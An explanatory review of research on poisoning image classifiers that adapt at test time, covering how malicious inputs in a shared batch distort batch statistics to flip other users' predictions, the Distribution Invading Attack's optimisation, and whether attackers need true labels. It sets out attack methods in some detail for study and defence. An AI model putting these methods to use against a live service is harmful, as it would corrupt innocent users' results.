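# Attacks on test-time adaptation when the attacker has no labels

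## How does test-time adaptation let one user's input change another user's prediction?

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning methods that update a trained model while it is in use, from the unlabelled inputs it receives for classification. Conventionally, developers train an image classifier on labelled examples, freeze its parameters and deploy it. This works while the incoming images resemble the training images. A mismatch between the two is called *distribution shift*. Ordinary causes include changes of lighting with the weather and noise from a degrading sensor (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*).

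The relevant shift here is covariate shift, which *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x) \neq q(x)$, that leaves the relation between an input and its correct label unchanged, $p(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a dog in fog is still "dog", but a classifier trained on clear pictures may miss it. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on clean images had an error of 40.8 per cent on a heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Adaptation reduced the error to 14.3 per cent without using labels or returning to the training data.

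Most of these methods learn from a *batch*, a group of inputs that the system processes and adapts to together. Nado and colleagues point out that graphics processors and similar chips run efficiently when they handle hundreds or thousands of examples at once, so large services already group incoming queries. A group may contain queries from different people. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, consider a shared service whose batches mix inputs from several sources, some of which an attacker controls. A *malicious sample* is an input that the attacker has crafted and submitted, and a *benign sample* is one that the attacker has not altered, usually another user's.

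### Two ways a batch changes the model

The first way runs through normalisation. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each with many channels, and each channel puts out numbers (*activations*) that rise or fall with some feature of the image. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which bring the activations of a channel to a common scale:

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

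Here $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation, and implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The layer then applies a learned scale and shift, $\gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$. Conventionally, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are running averages computed during training and then fixed. Nado and colleagues proposed recomputing them from each test batch, which takes a one-line code change. Later papers call this TeBN, for test-time batch normalisation, and the recomputed mean and variance are the *batch statistics*. If fog lowers a channel's activations across a whole batch, subtracting the batch's own mean removes much of the fog's effect. Nado and colleagues also note that fixed statistics have the advantage of keeping the prediction for one input independent of the other inputs in the batch.

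The second way is a gradient step on an unsupervised loss, that is, a small change of parameters that reduces some quantity the system can compute without labels. Wang and colleagues chose the entropy of the model's predictions, and named their method TENT after it:

$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p(\hat{y}_c)\,\log p(\hat{y}_c)$$

where $p(\hat{y}_c)$ is the probability the model assigns to class $c$. Entropy measures indecision. With two classes and natural logarithms, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, a split of 90 to 10 has 0.33, and complete certainty has zero. TENT computes this over the batch and moves every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ a little in the direction that lowers it, leaving the rest of the network alone; the scales and shifts make up less than 1 per cent of the parameters. The justification is empirical. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Wang and colleagues found that predictions with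 lower entropy were also wrong less often.

Minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. TENT avoids this by optimising shared parameters over the whole batch. Because the parameters are shared, one user's image can change the model's prediction for another user's image.

The two updates differ in timing. Batch statistics take effect in the same pass that produces the predictions, and under TeBN the next batch's statistics replace them. By default, TENT takes its gradient step after predicting the current batch, so the step affects only later inputs, but the change stays in the parameters and later steps build on it. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Distribution Invading Attack, models a service that updates before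 it predicts, so both updates affect the current batch.

Recomputing the statistics also reduces error more than the gradient step does. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues measured 17.3 per cent error with recomputed statistics alone, which accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points by which TENT reduced error. The proportions are similar on CIFAR-100, where error fell from 67.2 to 42.6 per cent with recomputed statistics and to 37.3 per cent with the gradient step added. On these figures, an operator who went back to fixed statistics for safety would lose most of the benefit of adaptation.

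### The later methods

TENT's successors mostly try to keep bad samples out of the gradient step or limit their effect on it. EATA (Niu and colleagues) skips samples with high entropy and samples whose predictions resemble those it has already learned from, and it penalises large changes to the parameters that matter most for ordinary, uncorrupted inputs. SAR, introduced in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), also drops unreliable samples, favours parameter values around which the entropy changes little, and restores the original parameters when the running average of the entropy falls so low that the model has probably collapsed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes two more methods, SoTTA and CoTTA. SoTTA keeps a memory bank of samples and admits only those the model classifies with high confidence.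 CoTTA trains the model towards the averaged predictions of a slowly changing "teacher" copy over several altered views of each image, and randomly restores some parameters during adaptation.

These safeguards address accidental failures, and none of them checks who sent a sample. EATA's filter also controls only which samples enter the gradient step. The system must run the whole batch through the network before it can compute any sample's entropy, and by then every sample has already affected the batch statistics.

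Normalisation-based adaptation is still used. The 2026 survey describes it as needing little computation, but as reliable only when the batch statistics are representative and the stream of inputs is stable. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which compares methods on a model that links images with text, found that adapting normalisation layers works much better against image corruptions than against natural or fine-grained shifts. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) keeps SAR's filtered entropy step and adds a constraint on the network's internal features. An attacker can make the batch statistics unrepresentative. Nado and colleagues assumed that the inputs in a batch are drawn independently from one target distribution, and an attacker who crafts an input to distort the batch deliberately breaks that assumption.

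### A worked example with five inputs

Take one channel in one normalisation layer and a batch of five images. The four benign images produce the activations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the fifth image comes from somebody else. Suppose that a positive normalised output means class A and a negative one class B. (A real network combines a great many such numbers, but one is enough to show the effect.)

If the fifth user submits an image with an activation of 2.5, the mean is 12.5/5 = 2.5. The squared deviations add up to 5, so the variance is 5/5 = 1 and the standard deviation is 1. For the image with an activation of 3, the normalized value is (3 − 2.5)/1 = +0.5, and the model assigns that image to class A.

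If the fifth user now submits an image with an activation of 10, the mean rises to 20/5 = 4. The squared deviations add up to 50, so the variance is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3.16. The activation of 3 becomes (3 − 4)/3.16, or about −0.32, and the model now assigns that image to class B, even though its owner sent the same pixels in both cases.

| Benign activation | Normalised, fifth value 2.5 | Normalised, fifth value 10 |
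|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.63 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.32 |
| 4 | +1.5 | 0 |

The sign depends only on whether the activation is above or below the mean. If the fifth user submits any value above 5, the mean rises above 3 and the third image's sign flips. Any value above 10 also flips the fourth image's sign. With fixed statistics (say, a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1), the third image would have stayed at +0.5 whatever the fifth user sent.

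One image in five is a large share for an attacker to control. In a batch of 200, a single value of 10 among 199 others that average 2.5 shifts the mean by about 0.04, which changes the prediction only for images already very close to the decision boundary. But an attacker can submit several images, and a deep network repeats the normalisation many times. Wu and colleagues describe how a perturbed sample alters the statistics layer by layer, so that small shifts in many channels can add up. In their experiments, most attacks on a chosen image succeeded when 5 per cent of the batch was malicious.

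Some designs lack this route. Methods that adapt to one image at a time make an independent prediction for each input, so Wu and colleagues left them out. A network without batch normalisation layers has no batch statistics to distort, so only the gradient step connects one user with another.

### How this differs from older attacks

In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters an image so that a fixed model misclassifies it. The model's predictions for other users' images don't change. In *training-data poisoning*, the attacker plants altered examples in the training set, so the model learns something wrong before anyone uses it. This can harm every later user, but the attacker needs access to the training data.

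An attacker with roughly the access of an ordinary customer can poison a model that adapts at test time. The attacker submits unlabelled images to the running service, and the model then makes errors on images the attacker never touched. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) call this test-time data poisoning in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*.

In an *indiscriminate attack*, the attacker tries to raise the error rate on all benign samples. In a *targeted attack*, the attacker tries to make the model classify chosen inputs as a particular wrong class, the *target label*. For example, the attacker may want a stop sign to be classified as something else.

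### How an attacker finds the right image

The attacker in the example simply picked an activation of 10. A real attacker controls pixels, and has to work out which pixels will move thousands of activations in a useful direction. The usual tool is *projected gradient descent*. The attacker first writes down a loss, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its aim. For a targeted attack this can be the cross-entropy between the model's prediction for the victim's image and the target label, which is small when the model gives the target label a high probability. The attacker then starts from some ordinary image, sets the change $\delta$ to zero, and repeats one step:

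$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\delta} L$ gives, for every pixel of the malicious sample, the direction of change that would raise the loss. It can be computed because the malicious pixels affect the batch statistics, which affect the victim's prediction, and each step is differentiable. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit set by $\epsilon$.

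The *perturbation limit* $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. A common value is 8/255, or 8 levels on the 0 to 255 intensity scale, so a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere between 92 and 108. With a step size of 2/255, it could reach 108 after four steps in the same direction. If later steps raised it further, the projection would return it to 108.

Research on evasion attacks limits how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could simply replace it with a picture of something else. That reason does not apply when the victim's image stays untouched, so in most of their experiments Wu and colleagues required only that the attacker submit valid images. They added a limit for cases where somebody might inspect the submissions. Error rates obtained without a limit and at 8/255 therefore describe attackers who differ in how well they need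 to hide their changes.

The attacker needs a model on which to compute the gradient. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's current parameters. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker knows the architecture and the initial parameters, for instance because the operator started from a public checkpoint, but not the parameters after adaptation. The two settings are equivalent for a frozen model, but adaptation changes the parameters with every batch. Su and colleagues argue that the grey-box assumption is the realistic one, because the updates happen on the operator's servers. The attacker can't easily compensate for the missing parameters by querying the model. Many older attacks estimate a gradient by sending many near-identical queries, but under adaptation each query may itself change the model.

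Authors do not use terms such as "white-box" and "grey-box" uniformly, so readers need to check whether a "white-box" attacker has the labels. Nguyen and Nguyen's grey-box attacker does not know which adaptation method the service runs. *MedBN* (2024), which proposes a defence, mainly considers a white-box attacker who knows the model, the adaptation method and its defence, the whole batch, and the labels of the samples in it.

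### The three benchmarks

Nearly all the evidence on these attacks comes from CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and ran each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. The types fall into four groups:

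- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

They varied each corruption from image to image where they could, so each foggy image has its own fog. They also released a CIFAR-10 edition. CIFAR-100-C applies the same method to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

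The two CIFAR test sets hold 10,000 images each, so applying 15 corruptions at five severities produces 750,000 images from each set. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images become 3.75 million. Few studies use all of these images in the same way, and the choice of severity alone can change an error rate considerably. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to train on clean images and keep the corrupted ones for testing, so that a benchmark score reflects a shift that was absent from training.

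The corrupted-image test sets measure average performance under accidental corruptions, which their creators explicitly distinguished from worst-case performance against an adversary. To study attacks, researchers take a batch of these images, assign a few to an attacker, optimise those few, and measure the percentage of the others that the adapted model gets wrong, called the *benign error*.

The count requires correct answers, which the benchmarks supply. Snow or blur changes how a picture looks but not what it shows, so each corrupted image keeps the label of the clean original. The experimenter therefore has the *true label* of every image in the batch, including those that stand in for other users' queries. The labels are stored in the same file as the images, so an attack program can read them just as the scoring program can. On a working service, other users' queries arrive without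 labels, and an attacker who wanted them would have to guess, for example by taking the class that a copy of the model assigns (the *predicted label*, or pseudo-label).

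## Why did the first threat model give the attacker true labels?

The Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) uses other users' true labels in its formulas for two of its three goals, but Wu and colleagues do not mention labels when they describe what the attacker knows.

That passage is part of the *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker wants, can do and knows. The attacker can add a limited number of images to a batch and knows the model's parameters just before the batch arrives. The attacker can also read, but not alter, the other users' images in that batch; Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example of someone with this access. The attacker has no training data and no influence on training.

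Labels appear one section later, in the formula for the indiscriminate attack, which requires the correct labels of the benign samples. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues contrast DIA with training-data poisoning and write that "we only assume access to unlabeled test data". That description fits only part of their attack, as its construction shows.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

The attacker wants images that will make the model err after the service has adapted to them. Adaptation is itself an optimisation, so Wu and colleagues state the problem on two levels. They divide the model's parameters into $\theta_A$, which the service updates by gradient step, $\theta_B$, the batch statistics, and $\theta_F$, which stay fixed. With $X_{mal}$ for the malicious samples and $X_B$ for the whole batch, the attacker solves

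$$\min_{X_{mal}} \; L\big(f(\cdot\,; \theta^*(X_B))\big)$$

where $\theta^*(X_B)$ combines the fixed parameters with the two adapted parts:

$$\theta'_B = \{\mu(X_B), \sigma^2(X_B)\}, \qquad \theta^*_A = \arg\min_{\theta_A} L_{TTA}(X_B; \theta_A, \theta'_B, \theta_F)$$

The service's inner loss $L_{TTA}$ contains no true labels, because the service has none. For TENT, this loss is the entropy of the predictions. True labels can enter the problem only through the attacker's outer loss $L$.

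Solving this exactly would require rerunning the service's optimisation for every small change to the malicious pixels. Most adaptation methods take just one gradient step per batch, which makes the inner problem easier, but the attacker must still differentiate through that step, which is itself computed from a gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the step is too small to matter and set $\theta'_A \approx \theta_A$. This leaves a single-level problem in which the malicious images affect the predictions for the other images only through the batch statistics.

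The shortcut made little difference to the attack's success rate in their tests. With 40 malicious samples in a batch of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks on TENT succeeded in 83.87 per cent of trials with the shortcut and 82.80 per cent without it. The full two-level version took about ten times as long. With the shortcut, the attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service runs.

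The approximation gets worse when the service takes larger steps. When Wu and colleagues raised TENT's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005, the attack's success rate with five malicious samples on ImageNet-C fell from 75.73 to 52.00 per cent, although attacks with 20 malicious samples still succeeded every time. The approximation is useless for a network without batch normalisation layers, because such a network has no batch statistics to distort.

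The algorithm is a version of projected gradient descent, with the service's adaptation built into each step:

1. Start with the attacker's images and a perturbation of zero.
2. Add the perturbation to those images and combine them with the benign samples.
3. Run the batch through the model, recomputing the batch statistics.
4. In the two-level version only, apply the service's gradient step.
5. Compute the attacker's loss from the adapted model's predictions, and its gradient with respect to the perturbation.
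6. Take one projected gradient step on the malicious pixels.
7. Return to step 2 until the set number of rounds is complete.

The main experiments use 500 rounds and a step of 1/255. With no perturbation limit, that is enough to take a pixel from black to white. The choice of goal affects only step 5, so the attack could use a true label only in that step.

### Three losses and the labels in them

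In the plain targeted attack, the attacker picks one benign image $x_{tgt}$ and a wrong class $\dot{y}_{tgt}$ for it, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{tgt}; \theta^*(X_B)),\, \dot{y}_{tgt}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy. The only label in this formula is the target label, which the attacker chooses. The attacker does need to be sure that the target label is wrong, but someone who wants a particular stop sign misread already knows that it is a stop sign. In the experiments, Wu and colleagues chose both the image and the target label at random. A random draw from ten classes will hit the correct one about one time in ten unless the experimenter rules it out, and ruling it out takes the true label of one image.

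For the indiscriminate attack, the attacker minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}\big(f(X_{B \setminus mal}; \theta^*(X_B)),\, y_{B \setminus mal}\big)$$

Here $X_{B \setminus mal}$ stands for the benign samples and $y_{B \setminus mal}$ for their true labels. Because of the minus sign, minimising this expression raises the cross-entropy and pushes predictions away from the correct classes. In a batch of 200 with 40 malicious samples, the attacker needs the true labels of the other 160.

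The third goal is a stealthy targeted attack, which changes one prediction while keeping the model accurate on the rest of the batch. The attacker minimises the targeted loss plus a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{tgt}; \theta^*),\, \dot{y}_{tgt}\big) + \omega\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(X_{rest}; \theta^*),\, y_{rest}\big)$$

$X_{rest}$ contains every benign sample except the target, $y_{rest}$ holds their true labels, and the weight $\omega$ sets how much the attacker cares about stealth.

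True labels are an odd choice for this third goal. The added term falls whenever a benign prediction moves closer to the correct class, including for images that the model would have misclassified without an attack. But an operator without labels cannot measure accuracy, as Nguyen and Nguyen point out, and can only watch for unusual predictions. Their stealth term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, to compare the model's predicted probabilities for unaltered images with and without the attack. It needs no true labels and is closer to what such an operator could detect.

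Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* that DIA assumes access to the true labels of all test samples. This is a fair description of the indiscriminate attack, which has the same goal as the attack they propose. It is also fair for the stealthy attack, except that the stealthy attack does not use the target image's true label. The objection does not apply to the plain targeted attack, which Wu and colleagues used for most of their experiments. Wu and colleagues' remark about unlabelled test data is accurate only for the plain targeted loss.

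### Five kinds of label information

Some of the confusion comes from the word "labels", which can refer to several things, some much harder to obtain than others.

| Label information | How an attacker could get it | Role in DIA |
|---|---|---|
| True labels of benign samples | By identifying every image by eye, since the service does not hold them | Indiscriminate and stealthy losses |
| True labels of the attacker's own images | By looking at the images before submitting them | Listed among the algorithm's inputs, but absent from all three losses |
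| Predicted labels | By running a copy of the model on the images | None in the original losses |
| Target label | By choosing it | Targeted and stealthy losses |
| Labelled source data (training images with their correct classes) | From the operator, or from a public dataset | None; the threat model excludes training data |

An insider who has the model and can read the batch can easily compute predicted labels. This requires seeing the images, so an attacker who cannot see other users' images cannot compute predicted labels for them either.

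Labelled source data could partly replace both the unseen queries and their labels, because an attacker who uses training images as stand-ins for the queries also has the correct labels for those images. Wu and colleagues excluded training data from their main threat model. They did use training images as stand-ins in one targeted experiment, but that attack did not need the labels.

Later descriptions of DIA often omit that some of its results depend on true labels. Su and colleagues describe it by its access to the benign samples and the current model weights. Nguyen and Nguyen's table of threat models has columns for model knowledge, whether an attack is targeted, how selective it is and whether the attacker has other users' data, but none for labels.

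### Results with and without true labels

Wu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods: TeBN, TENT and four that train the model on its own predictions. They used batches of 200 images with corruptions at severity 3 of 5. The model was a 26-layer residual network for the CIFAR benchmarks and a 50-layer one for ImageNet-C. They treated each batch as a separate trial and ran 750 trials for each CIFAR benchmark and 375 for ImageNet-C.

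The table shows their results for TeBN, with no limit on how much the attacker could change the malicious images. Targeted success is the percentage of trials in which the model gave the chosen image the target label.

| Benchmark | Malicious samples | Targeted success (%) | Benign error without attack (%) | Benign error under indiscriminate attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 92.80 | 10.73 | 28.02 |
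| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | 100.00 | 34.52 | 58.41 |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 99.47 | 47.97 | 67.18 |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100.00 | 47.79 | 79.03 |

The objection from Rifat and colleagues does not apply to the targeted attack results, because those attacks do not use other users' true labels. They do rely on the insider's view of the batch. Their success rate on CIFAR-10-C also drops quickly when the attacker controls fewer images, from 55.47 per cent with 20 malicious samples to 25.87 per cent with 10.

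All the figures for indiscriminate attacks come from an attacker who had the true labels. On CIFAR-10-C, the 17.29-point rise in error rate over 160 benign samples is about 28 additional errors per batch, or fewer than one per malicious sample. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious samples caused about 56 additional errors among 180 benign ones, or nearly three per malicious sample.

The gradient step gave the five methods other than TeBN only a little protection against the single-level attack. With 40 malicious samples on CIFAR-10-C, targeted success against them ranged from 82.93 to 86.93 per cent. The indiscriminate attack, also with 40 malicious samples, raised TENT's benign error from 10.47 to 27.01 per cent.

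For the stealthy attack on CIFAR-10-C, Wu and colleagues set $\omega$ to 0.1. Accuracy on the other benign samples dropped by only about two points, while more than 75 per cent of the targeted attacks still succeeded. Because the stealth term used true labels, it is unclear whether an attacker without them could have kept accuracy as high.

Attack success also depended on the type of corruption. With five malicious samples on ImageNet-C, targeted attacks on TeBN succeeded in every trial with defocus blur but in only 48 per cent with altered brightness, the corruption on which the model makes the fewest errors. Each corruption type had 25 trials, so a single trial changes the success rate by four percentage points. Wu and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often at greater severities, which they attribute to the model's lower confidence in its predictions. If that is right,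 attacks work best in the conditions where operators have most reason to adapt the model.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues report an indiscriminate attack that needs no labels, gradients or knowledge of the model. They aimed it at test-time training, an older method that adapts by learning to predict how far an image has been rotated. The attacker submits upside-down images. With 40 of these in a batch of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, error on benign images rose from 14.50 to 25.39 per cent. The first study of these attacks therefore already included a label-free one, although it exploits the rotation task and so provides little evidence about TENT or TeBN.

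### Reasons for the assumption

Wu and colleagues do not explain why the attacker should have true labels, but in an appendix they write out the standard objectives of training-data poisoning and note that these guided the design of DIA's goals. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker alters training examples to raise the trained model's loss on test data, measured against the correct labels. Replacing training with adaptation gives DIA's indiscriminate loss, which still uses those labels. The labels may have been carried over with the formula. This is an inference, but it would explain why Wu and colleagues never mention them in the threat model.

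A second possible reason is that the loss matches the score, since both compare predictions with true labels. An attacker cannot run gradient descent on the benign error, because it stays constant until a prediction flips and then jumps, but cross-entropy changes smoothly. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the loss for that image is 0.36; at 0.4 it is 0.92, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Rifat and colleagues describe DIA's cross-entropy loss as a direct estimate of the risk the attacker wants to maximise, and add that nobody can calculate it without the labels. Wu and colleagues say only that the aim is to degrade performance on the benign samples as far as possible.

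Cross-entropy only roughly tracks the number of errors. Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.30 to the loss but usually causes no new error, because the prediction was almost certainly wrong already. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.4 adds only 0.56 but may flip the prediction. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can therefore raise the loss on images the model already gets wrong without causing new errors.

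The attacker's aim is also separate from the loss the attacker computes, since someone can want a service to make mistakes without being able to count them. Rifat and colleagues use true labels to state the aim of their own attack too, because an error is by definition a departure from the correct answer. They then look for something the attacker can calculate without those labels.

The strongest argument for the assumption is that security tests should consider the worst case. A defence that survives an attacker with the correct answers should also survive one without them, and the tester does not have to predict what a real attacker might find out. Wu and colleagues do not make this argument about labels. Rifat and colleagues use the phrase "worst-case scenario" for an insider's access to the latest model parameters, which they allow their own attacker. They do not extend this reasoning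 to labels, arguing that an insider would find the model's predictions on the server but no correct answers. This seems right for ordinary services. An insider could label the images by eye, but would have to label 160 of them and run the attack before the service processed the batch.

DIA with true labels also doesn't give an upper bound on the harm an attacker can do. Gradient descent finds a harmful set of images, but not necessarily the most harmful one, and Wu and colleagues expected that more rounds or several random starting points would strengthen the attack. Rifat and colleagues later obtained higher benign error on CIFAR-10-C with their label-free attack than with DIA using true labels. A model that withstands DIA with true labels may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker with less information.

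Convenience is probably also part of the explanation, since the benchmarks include the labels. No author gives this as a reason, and it would be hard to confirm.

Well before 2023, research on evasion attacks had offered an alternative to true labels, which was to use the model's own predictions. These attacks usually alter an image to raise the model's loss against the correct label. A real attacker can easily meet this requirement, because they supply the image and can see what it shows. Even so, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, advised against using true labels in some of these attacks because of an effect they called *label leaking*. They trained models on images altered in a single gradient step and found that the models could become more accurate on the altered images than on clean ones. The alteration depended so regularly on the correct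 label that a model could learn to recover the label from it. One of their remedies was to compute the step from the predicted label.

They were concerned with a flaw in training and evaluation, not with what an attacker could know. Using a model's predictions in place of true labels also introduces few errors when the model classifies most images correctly. But at severity 3 on ImageNet-C, TeBN misclassified nearly half of the images before any attack, so an attacker who relied on its predictions would start with nearly half of the labels wrong.

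## How much does the attack lose when predicted labels replace true ones?

Rifat and colleagues ran DIA's indiscriminate attack with the true labels of the benign samples, then again with the labels that the current model predicted for them. With predicted labels, the attack had almost no effect on CIFAR-10-C and only a weak one on the other benchmarks.

The attacker controlled 40 of the 200 images in each batch. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, took 100 gradient steps of 2/255, and knew the model's parameters after the previous batch. The CIFAR experiments used a 32-layer residual network and all 15 corruptions at all five severities. The ImageNet-C experiments used a 50-layer network and severity 3 only.

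With TeBN on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate on benign samples was 19.98 per cent without an attack, 34.11 per cent under DIA with true labels and 21.04 per cent under DIA with predicted labels. In a batch of 160 benign and 40 malicious samples, the attack therefore causes about 23 additional errors on benign samples with true labels, but fewer than two with predicted labels.

The *label gap* is the benign error under an attack with true labels minus the benign error under the same attack with predicted labels. Here it is 13.07 percentage points. The share of the added error that remains with predicted labels is also useful, because DIA does more damage on some benchmarks than on others. The error rates in the table below come from Rifat and colleagues' paper, and the last two columns are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

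| Benchmark | Method | No attack (%) | True labels (%) | Predicted labels (%) | Label gap (points) | Share of added error that survives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TeBN | 19.98 | 34.11 | 21.04 | 13.07 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 19.72 | 33.62 | 20.67 | 12.95 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100-C | TeBN | 51.44 | 64.21 | 52.21 | 12.00 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 49.39 | 62.64 | 52.67 | 9.97 | 25 |
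| ImageNet-C | TeBN | 43.78 | 51.54 | 46.29 | 5.25 | 32 |
| ImageNet-C | TENT | 42.33 | 50.65 | 45.11 | 5.54 | 33 |

When predicted labels replace true ones, the attack on EATA, SAR and SoTTA keeps 5 to 10 per cent of its effect on CIFAR-10-C, 10 to 15 per cent on CIFAR-100-C and 16 to 24 per cent on ImageNet-C.

The gap on ImageNet-C is small partly because DIA added only about eight points there even with true labels, so there was less damage to lose. With MobileNet-v2, a lighter network, DIA did far more damage on ImageNet-C, and TeBN's label gap was 14.06 points, slightly more than the 13.47 points on CIFAR-10-C. The share of the damage that survived with predicted labels still rose from 7 per cent on CIFAR-10-C to 10 per cent on CIFAR-100-C and 19 per cent on ImageNet-C.

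These shares are less precise than they look. Rifat and colleagues repeated the comparison with a grey-box attacker, which should not affect the results for TeBN, because its parameters never change from their initial values. Yet its error on CIFAR-100-C under DIA with true labels was 61.03 per cent in the grey-box runs and 64.21 per cent in the white-box runs. On ImageNet-C, the surviving share for TeBN was 26 per cent in the grey-box runs and 32 per cent in the white-box runs. If the CIFAR runs covered every image, each contained 3,750 batches, too many for chance alone to explain a three-point difference, so some other detail of the set-up must have changed. Small differences between methods or benchmarks may therefore mean nothing, but the collapse on CIFAR-10-C is much larger than this discrepancy and appears in both sets of runs.

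### Are the predicted labels simply too noisy?

Rifat and colleagues attribute the failure to the many wrong labels the attacker gets when the distribution shift makes the model mispredict. If this were the whole cause, the attack should lose the most effect where the model errs most. But it loses more than nine-tenths of its effect on CIFAR-10-C, where about 80 per cent of TeBN's predictions are right, and about two-thirds on ImageNet-C, where only 56 per cent are. The reverse pattern doesn't hold either. CIFAR-100-C has the most wrong predictions, but the share of the attack's effect that survives there lies between the other two for most methods and is the lowest of the three for TeBN. The benchmarks also differ in image size, number of classes and network, so comparing them gives weak evidence.

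A calculation within one benchmark is more informative. Let $e$ be the share of benign samples that the model misclassifies before the attack, and suppose that the attack changes each prediction with the same probability $q$, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Every right prediction that changes becomes an error. A wrong prediction that changes may become right, or may move to another wrong class. The added error is therefore at least

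$$(1-e)\,q - e\,q = q(1-2e)$$

which is $0.6q$ at $e = 0.2$.

The results with true labels suggest a value for $q$. On CIFAR-10-C, DIA added 14.13 points to TeBN's error, so it must have changed at least 17.7 per cent of the predictions that had been right. If the attack with predicted labels changed predictions at that rate, it would add at least 10.6 points, but it added 1.06. Wrong labels, counted one by one, should reduce the attack's effect by at most a quarter, but the effect fell by 92 per cent.

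The assumption of equal probabilities may not hold. Wang and colleagues found that wrong predictions tend to be less confident, so an attack may change them more easily. Suppose the attack still turned about 23 right predictions per batch into errors, as it did with true labels. To end up with fewer than two additional errors, it would also have to correct about 21 of the 32 predictions that were initially wrong. That seems unlikely, because the loss only pushes an image away from its predicted class and contains no information about which other class is correct. An experimenter could check this by counting how many predictions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

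On the other two benchmarks, the calculation does not rule out the noise explanation. At TeBN's error rate on ImageNet-C, at least 22 per cent of the added error should remain, and 32 per cent did. On CIFAR-100-C, more than half the predicted labels are wrong, so the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out.

### What else could weaken the attack?

If the attacker takes the labels from the same adapted model that DIA attacks, a predicted label equals the true label wherever the model is right. On CIFAR-10-C, about 128 of the 160 terms in the attacker's loss are then identical in both versions of the attack. The other 32 might still matter more than their number suggests, because cross-entropy does not give every image the same weight. Its gradient with respect to $z_c$, the network's raw score for class $c$, is

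$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the model is right about an image with a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the labelled class has a size of 0.01. If the model is wrong and gives the correct class only 0.05, the size with a true label is 0.95. With these invented but plausible values, the 128 right images contribute a total of 1.3 and the 32 wrong ones 30.4.

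The attack uses only the sign of the total gradient, so dividing every gradient by a hundred changes nothing unless values round to zero. The gradients' relative sizes do matter, because they decide which images determine the sign. Suppose the model gives its wrong predictions a probability of 0.6. With predicted labels, each of the 32 misclassified images then has a gradient of 0.4, for a total of 12.8, still ten times the total for the correctly classified ones. Most of the gradient would push wrong predictions away from wrong classes, which can't add an error.

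With true labels, the same 32 misclassified images would make the attack more harmful. Su and colleagues observed that maximising cross-entropy on an image tends to raise the probability of the most confident class other than the correct one. If the model already misclassifies the image, that class is its current prediction, so the attack would strengthen the existing error. The shared batch statistics could then draw other images towards the same classes. If so, label noise explains the collapse because of how strongly the mislabelled images affect the attack, not how many there are. To test this, an experimenter could give DIA the true labels but leave the 32 misclassified images out of the loss. If the benign error then fell to about 21 per cent, the attack would depend on those images.

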